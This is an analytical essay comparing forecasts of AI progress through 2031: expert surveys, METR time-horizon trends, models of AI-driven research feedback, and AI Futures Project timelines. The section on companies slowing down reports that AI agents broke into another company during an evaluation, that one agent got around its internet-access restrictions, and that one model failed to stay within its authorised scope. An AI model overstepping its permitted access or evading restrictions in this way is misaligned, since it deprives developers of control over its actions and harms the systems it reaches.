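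A year later, each side looks right about a different part of the scenario. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon means that AI can already do about half of the eight-hour software jobs, at least on METR's tidy tasks. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, if they hold up, go beyond a scenario in which AI rarely solves hard problems in new ways. But METR's two-minute horizon for making coffee suggests that household robots are still well behind. Someone who correctly expected fast progress in software and slow progress in robotics would not have known which scenario to favour.

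In Waves 9 and 10, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what would follow if the scenarios of slow or rapid progress by 2030 came true. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from about $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid. In Wave 10, covered in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts estimated that US chatbot users would need to be paid an average of about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid.

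These forecasts suggest that experts expect the effects of AI to lag well behind its abilities. In the institute's rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Yet experts forecast cybercrime losses only about 50% higher than in the slow scenario, which seems a small difference for so large a gap in ability. The forecasts do not include a probability that progress will be rapid.

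Headlines from LEAP's short summaries are worth checking against the full reports. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post on Wave 5 left out important nuance about when superforecasters expect AI to beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because its business depends on human forecasters, but the problem with the 23% figure shows that summaries do sometimes leave out important nuance.

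### What do AI researchers expect?

AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026. It asks researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells them to ignore tasks for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

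The new survey gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, according to the Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* ("It isn't only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid") (Portfolio, 2026). That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

Researchers answered the latest AI Impacts survey in December 2024, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a time horizon of one hour. The panelists in LEAP's Wave 8 had seen 16 more months of progress. If AI Impacts repeated its survey today, the date might well be earlier than 2042, since it has moved earlier every time.

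The 2042 date also depends partly on how analysts processed the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that in earlier rounds each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fitted a curve to each researcher's answers and then combined the curves, and both steps required judgement. If they handled the 2024 answers in the same way, 2042 is the year when the combined curve reaches 50%, not a year that half the researchers named. Such a curve can also give much earlier dates a substantial chance, as in the 2023 survey, where it reached 10% by 2027.

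The wording of the question matters even more. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. That date has also moved closer, from 2116 in the 2023 survey. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation, so the two dates should be close. AI Impacts is not sure why they are so far apart. Perhaps a question about occupations makes people think of trust, responsibility and parts of the work that nobody lists as tasks.

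The AI Impacts survey is hard to compare with LEAP. HLMI sounds harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet its date is eight years earlier than LEAP's 2050, even though LEAP's date assumes that AGI arrives this century. One reason may be that AI Impacts asks only whether the technology is feasible, whereas LEAP requires a product on the market that most panelists accept as AGI. The respondents also differ, since over half of LEAP's experts are economists or work on policy. However, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between LEAP's groups of experts, so the definitions probably explain more of the gap than the professions do.

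AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that researchers at leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. If company researchers expect faster progress, having too few of them would make the survey's forecast date later. The survey has asked the same kind of people much the same question for eight years, so it is better evidence of how researchers' opinions have shifted than of what AI will be able to do in 2030.

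### Forecasters who choose themselves

Metaculus forecasters volunteer rather than being invited as part of a sample. They can change their answers after each new result, so the group's dates can change sooner after news than those from a monthly or yearly survey. The drawback is that only people who find the question interesting take part. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard described Metaculus as optimistic about AI and popular in communities where many people expect AGI soon.

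Bouchard argued that LEAP's slow scenario was too fast to be a minimum, because even Metaculus forecasters, an optimistic crowd, expected household robots later. In December 2025, their median date for a reliable and general household robot was mid-2032, about a year and a half after the scenario's robots were due. But the scenario's robots were slow and sometimes needed help, so a "reliable and general" robot sounds like a harder target, and the gap may mean less than Bouchard thought.

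An online poll of 103 AI researchers, which the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026, produced much earlier dates for AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) ("Researchers warn about the greatest risk of AI") reports that 22% of them thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. In total, about two-thirds thought that AGI already existed or would by 2031. Over half also thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so some respondents must think that the breakthrough is close or has already happened.

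The poll is small, and its respondents may not be typical. It also used a much looser definition than LEAP, requiring a system to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. A system could meet that standard many years before it outperformed the top tenth of professionals in every desk job, so a researcher could answer "within two years" in this poll and "2050" in LEAP without contradiction.

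## What could make the next five years much faster or slower than the trend?

Trend lines assume that AI research keeps its present pace, and few survey questions cover what would happen if it didn't. The pace could rise sharply if AI systems took over much of that research, because better AI would do better research and so produce still better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

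AI already does part of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people wrote the company's code in 2021, then got short snippets from chatbots, and later used agents that can write entire files. But this feedback from AI to AI research doesn't have to make progress accelerate, so a five-year forecast depends on how strong the feedback is. In a research note, METR (2026) points out that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. Some mean any such feedback, some mean only feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, and some mean research that no longer needs people.

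### When does the loop accelerate?

According to the research organisation Forethought, when a system's outputs can become its inputs, growth accelerates only if each doubling of the inputs takes less time than the one before.

If AI did all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips, doubling its software's efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But the next improvement would probably be harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research.

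Let r be the number of doublings in software efficiency that come from each doubling of research effort. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, with twice as many researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before.

The loop accelerates only if r is greater than 1. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months. If r is 2, each later doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, and efficiency would become infinite after about 27 months, so in practice some limit would have to slow the growth before then. If r is 1, efficiency keeps doubling every eight months. If r is 0.5, the first three doublings take 8, 16 and 32 months, and a fourth would not finish within five years.

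Past growth rates, measured on a logarithmic scale, provide an estimate:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that efficiency triples every year. It assumes that research effort also triples, because staff at the leading companies has grown 2x to 3x a year and the world's AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3x a year. Equal growth rates make r equal to 1, which is exactly on the border.

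The growth rates of efficiency and research effort are both uncertain. If research effort grows 3x a year, r is 2.1 with efficiency growing 10x a year, one Epoch AI researcher's best guess. It is 0.83 with efficiency growing 2.5x a year, Gundlach and colleagues' figure for pretraining at the largest scale. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort now grows much faster than 3x a year and efficiency growth hasn't sped up, r has fallen.

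### What if AI does only part of the research?

The simple model leaves people out. As long as they do part of the work, that part limits the overall speed-up. If coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes

0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.55

of its former time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. To make research five times faster, AI would have to do about nine-tenths of the work at ten times the speed.

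This calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same projects. When coding takes less work, they can also try ideas that used to need too much programming, so the real gain may be larger. But they still need chips to test those ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. If coding speeds up but the supply of chips doesn't grow faster, more experiments will have to wait.

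AI may also improve some parts of the software much faster than others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause "growth spurts". One easy target is the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip, because a computer can quickly test whether a new version is faster. If the existing code reaches 50% of the maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. After that, progress slows again unless AI has learned to improve the other parts.

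Better software may also need more chips before it is much use. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the newer methods helped more at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is greater than T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more compute. They don't claim that AI really works this way. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scales simply because they expected to keep getting more chips.

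### How strong is the feedback now?

When people and AI share the research, the condition has two more factors:

r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better software) > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the last factor at 6.5, which means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. With r at 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, so each point must increase research effort by about 15%.

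Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering work. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic's published safety report on the model) in April 2026, Anthropic staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. The figure also measures only how much faster people work, and labour is just one input to research. If the true gain is twofold, each point adds only about 4%.

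The conclusion also depends on r. If software efficiency grows 10x a year, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. However, the ECI trend is a reason to doubt the 10x figure. With compute growing 4x a year and efficiency 3x, the 6.5 estimate implies that the best score should rise by about 16 points a year, close to the observed 14. With efficiency growing 10x a year, it should rise by about 24.

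So the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but it may be getting stronger. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and each point may now add more than it did at the start. Cunningham and colleagues report that by April 2026 Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. In METR's note, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

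The best ECI score has risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024. It would be rising by about 28 points a year if the loop had already doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic has also found no sustained twofold acceleration.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) warns against judging the self-improvement loop by the speed of progress. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. The effects of an improvement grow from one generation of models to the next if the number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. The number can rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be fast while it is still below 1. The 2024 speed-up may be an example of the second case, since it came with reasoning models, before AI was doing much research.

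### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to take over much more of the research soon. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update, in the second half of 2026, moved its dates slightly earlier again.

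In that update, the AI Futures Project introduced a new method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2x, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder will arrive when uplift reaches 20x. The time left is then

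5 × log2((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which leads to a date in 2028. The next table shows how much the answer changes with other starting values.

| Coding uplift now | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Time until uplift reaches 20x |
|---|---|---|
| 4x (Anthropic staff survey) | 5 months | 13 months |
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | 21 months |
| 1.04x (low end of a METR study) | 5 months | 44 months |

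Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. METR thinks its study understated the uplift, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

The doubling time is harder to estimate than the present uplift. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift was 1.25x with a model from September 2025 and 4x with Mythos Preview seven months later, which would mean a doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to colleagues who think growth is slower. But the two surveys may not be comparable, because the 1.25x was the median answer from people picked for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x was a geometric mean.

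The group also estimates the date from METR's time horizon and from AI companies' revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. All three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for somewhat more confidence. This agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the same few people chose the important values for all three methods. They say they tried not to look at the results first, except for Eli Lifland, who saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his values for it.

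Even 20x faster coding might not be enough for a self-sustaining loop. The group thinks the ECI is rising by 15 points a year, or about 6 points every five months. If uplift minus one doubles about every 6 points, each point increases coding speed by at most about 11%, which is below the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues calculate is needed. For the loop to sustain itself, r would have to be greater than 1 or AI would have to take over other work, such as choosing which experiments to run. The group's full model includes that skill, which it calls research taste.

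Brendan Halstead, another member, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His version of the model gave 70% and nearly 90%, but he thought those figures were too confident. Lifland also forecast later dates than his model produced, because the model might contain mistakes and data could be a bottleneck.

All these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government restriction or a voluntary pause would make the dates later. The group's latest model also includes the time needed to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software, which makes an extremely fast rise in capability after the Automated Coder less likely.

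### Could three to five years of progress fit into one?

80,000 Hours thinks the feedback loop could compress three to five years of AI progress into less than one. At the usual 12x a year, three years of progress multiplies effective compute by 1,728. If training compute still grew only 4x in that year, software efficiency would have to improve 432-fold instead of threefold, which is between five and six years of software progress at the normal pace. Compressing five years of AI progress would take about ten years' worth. Faster coding alone can't do this if coding is only half the work. AI would have to do nearly all the research, and the companies would need enough chips to test its ideas.

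AI companies could add a second feedback loop by spending their growing revenue on more chips. AI could also speed up research in other fields, such as chip design. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model both effects in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, where growth in the model becomes infinite, within six years. The six years start with software research already fully automated. That hasn't happened yet, so even if the simulation is right, most of the effect might come after 2031.

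In a pilot survey published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked ten superforecasters and eight experts, who had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, about a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute. They estimated the chance that, at some point before 2029, it would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. At 12x a year, six years of growth would multiply effective compute by about three million.

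The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration was most likely in post-training, and neither expected one in the growth of physical computing power. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by about the end of 2026, so the deadline is now close.

METR also asked how the forecasts would change if AI reached certain milestones by 2027. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended research projects that take a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, from 20% to 20.5%. Beating people at the day-long problems in RE-Bench would have changed little, since many participants already expected it. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert participants thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters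 were still sceptical.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what would happen to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The median expert gave each event a chance of more than 18%, and the median superforecaster less than 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but this didn't close the gap. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

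With only 18 participants, replacing one or two could have noticeably changed the medians. Effective compute is also hard to measure when the models are very different. Under METR's definition, developers would have about three months to adapt the old methods to more compute, and an imagined panel of experts would then compare the models' economic value to decide whether the old methods had matched the new model. Some participants' written reasons suggest that they understood the question differently.

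### Can a million AI researchers divide the work?

Most models of the loop assume that more AI researchers always make research faster, even if each one adds less than the last. The economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, who also worked on Cunningham's paper, thinks this is wrong when the number of researchers becomes very large. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he points out that a second factory can double output by doing the same thing as the first, but a second research team adds little if it makes the same discovery. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful parts and then combine the results.

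Some research also has to happen in sequence. If each experiment takes two weeks and its design depends on the result of the last one, a team can do only 26 rounds a year, however many researchers it has. More chips let it run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each round. The researchers also need to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and agree on where to look next.

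Trammell therefore proposes that effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the amount of research effort or the technology for dividing and combining it. Tools that let many AI agents work as a team are an early example of this technology. If these tools improve as quickly as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual prediction of an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than AI technology as a whole, the explosion comes later. If they only keep up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

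AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. He also thinks AI could speed up research without adding researchers, by becoming more intelligent or developing better judgement. But copies of today's models tend to share the same blind spots, so a thousand copies are less useful than a thousand different scientists. Nobody knows which of these effects is most likely.

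He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and the same amount of time, to see when additional agents begin to duplicate work. Until someone runs this experiment, a simulation with millions of AI researchers relies on a guess about how much they can achieve together.

### Work that nobody can easily check

Apart from shortages of chips, power and money, the main argument for slower progress is that developers can't easily train AI on work that a computer can't check, such as business strategy. Companies often don't have data on how people do such jobs, and an automated AI researcher would also struggle to tell good performance from bad.

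This could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration, in which AI quickly improves at programming, mathematics and optimising its own training but progresses slowly in other work. Scores on AI research benchmarks would then rise much faster than AI's value to the economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

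*State of play of AI progress*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, similarly argues that rising benchmark scores are less impressive because developers can buy training data that looks practically identical to the questions, even if they don't train on the questions themselves. It argues that models get good at a task mainly because developers focus on it, and that each further task becomes more expensive to solve. It also argues that progress in the areas people measure is continuing but not accelerating. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that progress has accelerated, but that evidence comes largely from programming and mathematics.

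80,000 Hours replies that training on checkable problems also helps with other work. OpenAI's o1, for example, improved at legal reasoning although OpenAI doesn't seem to have trained it specifically for that. Judging a strategy is also usually easier than inventing one, so developers can have an AI grade other AIs' answers and train on the grades, though this takes longer and needs more computing power. The AI Futures Project cites early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. But those tests used tasks with checkable answers, so they show little about the kind of judgement that is hardest to train.

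The reply also leaves open whether the recent pace can continue. In 2024, reinforcement learning used only a tiny share of training compute, so developers could increase it much faster than the total. 80,000 Hours says it now uses more than half, so it can grow only about as fast as training compute as a whole. If much of the speed-up since 2024 came from that one-time shift, progress could slow even if companies keep buying chips at the same rate.

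### Learning on the job

Current AI models still largely lack continual learning, in which a model keeps updating itself as it works, much as a person gets better at a new job over the first few months. A model's internal settings, called weights, usually stay fixed after training, so what it picks up during a task has to go into notes or into the limited amount of text it can work with at once.

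METR's outside contractors worked more slowly than the maintainers of its software, which shows how much experience with a particular job can matter. If AI stays at the level of a talented newcomer, its success on self-contained tasks will overstate what it can do in a job that depends on knowing the people, the products and past problems.

But a forecast that AI will still lack this ability in 2031 assumes that nobody will find a good method in five years, and reasoning models changed the trend within a year or so. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI trained only for narrow research might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples or update their weights during use, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

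### Companies can also choose to slow down

Developers may delay building or releasing a model, as some did in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

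In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Reuters soon reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

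The September pause is especially relevant to the feedback loop, because an AI that can't use tools can't run experiments. Halstead thinks honesty and alignment (whether an AI reliably does what its developers intend) could become the main obstacle to an Automated Coder. A company gains little from an automated programmer if its staff have to check all its work for signs of cheating.

The pauses themselves probably had little effect on the five-year total. At 14 ECI points a year, two weeks of lost progress is about half a point. A pause at one company doesn't stop its competitors, and work on data centres can continue while training is paused. If every developer lost a full year, a five-year rise in effective compute at 12x a year would shrink from about 250,000x to about 21,000x. Nothing on that scale has happened, though Altman and Brockman's November proposal for limits on AI would need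 several companies to show restraint at the same time.

Competition makes this kind of agreement difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under its new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

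The public can also slow AI down. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion, which is small next to the $770 billion that the largest cloud companies expect to spend in 2026 alone.

When companies hold back models, the best AI that exists can also be more capable than the best AI people can use. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when it was already capable enough to test. A forecast for 2031 could therefore be right about the models inside companies but too high for the ones on sale.

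## How far apart are the projections, and why?

Most projections for 2030 and 2031 are hard to compare because some give an amount of computing power, some a test score and some a year. One question in LEAP's Wave 8 survey, from April and May 2026, allows a fair comparison. Panelists forecast the date of an event on METR's time-horizon chart, and extending the chart's trend gives another date for the same event.

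### One event, dated by trend and by judgement

The Forecasting Research Institute gave panelists a baseline of 1.5 hours for the longest time horizon at 80% success on 20 April 2026, and asked when a model would reach eight hours. The number of doublings this takes is

log2(8 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 2.4.

The horizon reaches eight hours in February 2027 if it doubles every four months, close to METR's rate since 2023, and in September 2027 if it doubles every seven months, METR's original rate. The panel's median dates were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The experts' date is about three years later than either trend date. Superforecasters came closest to the trend, although they had expected slightly less progress than experts in LEAP's first three waves.

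Panelists also forecast the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026. Combining the two answers shows how fast each group expected the horizon to grow before and after that date. The table places each group's eight-hour date in the middle of its median year.

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Median year for eight hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
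| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 15 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 34 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 89 months |

All three groups expected growth in 2026 to be close to METR's seven-month trend and then to slow sharply. The experts' median answers imply that the doubling time would become almost five times longer. The calculation is rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

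A forecaster who accepts the trend for 2026 but answers 2030 must believe that something will interrupt the trend soon after 2026. A shortage of chips, power or money could do so, but Epoch AI doesn't expect power to hold developers back before 2028 or financing to be the immediate limit. The mark is also only one or two doublings beyond the forecasts for the end of 2026, so a shortage would have little time to matter.

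A forecaster could also be undecided between two very different futures. Suppose she gives a 45% chance that the trend continues and models reach eight hours in 2027, and a 55% chance that progress stalls and they reach it after 2029. Her median is about 2030, even though she thinks 2027 is almost as likely as a later date. If she moves ten percentage points from the stall to the trend, her median becomes 2027.

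Panelists may also have given late dates because the question depends on measurements. METR warns that it may not measure a model until some time after its release, and may skip some models. This could explain a delay of months, but hardly one of three years. Some panelists may instead have been thinking of ordinary software work, where AI does worse than on METR's tasks.

It is unclear whether a model has already reached eight hours. Claude Mythos Preview had passed three hours by May, and the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 4 to 10 hours.

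### The main projections side by side

Governments and international bodies have also published scenarios for 2030. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four, written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Progress stalls in one scenario, slows in another, continues in a third and accelerates in the fourth. Each scenario includes estimates of the length of task AI could complete in mid-2030.

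The next table lists these estimates with the main projections from earlier sections. Rows with the same letter give forecasts of the same quantity or event, so they can be compared. Rows marked with a dash can't be compared directly with any other row.

| Measure and source | Target date | Central value | Range | Conditions | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute (80,000 Hours' rates) | Five years ahead | 250,000x | 33,000x to 100 million x | Compute grows 4x a year; the range covers efficiency gains of 2x to 10x a year | – |
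| 50% time horizon in software (METR's trend) | February 2031 | 96 working years | 16 to 820 working years | The trend since 2023 continues from 12 hours | A |
| 50% time horizon in software (Hobbs and colleagues) | Mid-2030 | None; 24 days if progress continues | 4 hours to over a month | The range covers all four scenarios | A |
| Best ECI score (Epoch AI's trend) | September 2031 | 237 to 242 | 197 to 272 | 14 to 15 points a year; the range runs from 6 points a year to a doubling of the rate halfway through | – |
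| FrontierMath, first three tiers (Murphy and colleagues) | End of 2030 | 75% | A quarter of experts said 60% or less; 23% said 90% or more | Forecasts from 2025 | – |
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success (METR's trend) | Forecasters give a date | 2027 | February to September 2027 | Doubling every four to seven months from 1.5 hours | B |
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success (Forecasting Research Institute) | Forecasters give a date | 2030 (experts) | 2028 (superforecasters) to 2037 (public) | None | B |
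| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | Forecasters give a date | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) | Halstead gives 60% by January 2030 | No deliberate slowdown | – |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Forecasters give a date | 2050 (experts) | 2039 to 2065 | Most panelists agree before 2100 that it exists | – |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Forecasters give a date | 2042 | 2098 if the question is about occupations | Feasibility, not adoption | – |

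The two rows marked A look closer than they are because they use different units. Hobbs and colleagues define a month as 43,830 minutes, counting every hour of a calendar month. Their 24 days are therefore 576 hours of human work, which would take someone working normal hours about three and a half months.

METR's trend gives a horizon of 96 working years, about 330 times the 576 hours that Hobbs and colleagues project. Three differences in method account for the gap, and the largest is the choice of which past years to fit. Hobbs and colleagues start from a horizon of 137 minutes. Starting instead from the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, with a similar doubling time, makes the result for mid-2030 about 6 times as long. Using METR's faster rate since 2023 in place of its rate since 2019 multiplies the result by another 17. Moving the target date from mid-2030 to February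 2031 multiplies it by another 3.

### Different measures and different end points

Some projections that seem to disagree could all be correct, because they describe the same progress on different scales. If current trends hold, the next five years will bring a 250,000-fold rise in effective compute, a 16,000-fold rise in task length and about 70 more ECI points.

The year a forecast gives depends on what has to happen by then. AI Impacts' dates for every task and for every occupation, for example, are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, separates three things people may mean by the arrival of AGI, which are that the technology exists, that organisations use it, or that it has transformed society. It reports that even with a fixed definition, the framing of a question can shift answers by 10 to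 15 years. The gap between AI Impacts' 2042 and LEAP's 2050 is only eight years, so it is weak evidence that the two groups disagree.

The RAND review also concludes that definitions explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Researchers directed, checked and revised the review, but language models drafted most of its text, so it is more useful as a guide to other work than as independent evidence. LEAP's data do support its conclusion about definitions, since LEAP's panelists answered the same questions with the same definitions and still disagreed widely.

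### The shape of the curve

Two forecasters can agree on the present rate of growth and still disagree about 2031 if one expects the rate to change. Hobbs and colleagues assume in their slow scenario that each doubling of task length takes 30% longer than the one before. In their accelerating scenario, each takes 10% less time. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

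d × (1 − q^n) ÷ (1 − q) months.

When q is 1, this becomes d × n, which describes ordinary exponential growth. The table shows how much task length would grow if the first doubling took seven months.

| Length of each doubling | Growth after one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% longer than the last | 3.0x | 6.5x | 29x |
| Same as the last | 3.3x | 11x | 380x |
| 10% shorter than the last | 3.4x | 16x | 360,000x |

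The projections are too close to distinguish with METR's measurements after one year, but after five years the highest is more than 10,000 times the lowest. A forecaster therefore can't use a year of recent data to choose between them and has to rely on an argument about future investment, research or chip supply.

The accelerating curve rises to infinity after 70 months, so it can't be taken literally for long. Hobbs and colleagues stop all their curves at a task length of one month because they think the measure breaks down beyond that. They also call their assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last "relatively arbitrary". Their accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 if the reduction were 30%, in 2034 if it were 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

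The same method gives very different results for different kinds of work. Hobbs and colleagues use doubling times of about three months for mathematics questions, four months for operating a computer and 20 months for self-driving. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold. A forecaster thinking of driving will therefore expect much less progress by 2031 than one thinking of mathematics, even if both trust the trends.

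### Whether AI speeds up its own development

Most forecasts of very fast progress depend on AI doing AI research. How much this speeds up progress depends on r, the return on research effort. In a simple model where the first doubling takes eight months, software efficiency grows about 180-fold in five years if r is 1, but only a little more than eightfold if r is 0.5. If r is above 1, growth accelerates. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so people who accept the same evidence can expect very different outcomes.

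Epoch AI's projection of training compute and METR's straight line don't model this feedback. They assume only that past growth continues, so they include future feedback only if it keeps growth at its old rate. The AI Futures Project models feedback directly. Its dates could be too early if AI is slow to learn how to choose good experiments, and the trend lines could be too low if AI learns this quickly.

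### Whether test results carry over to real work

Forecasters who agree about test scores may still disagree about what AI will do outside the tests. Those who trust METR's chart will expect AI to do long projects sooner than those who trust OpenAI's records of its agents' work for researchers.

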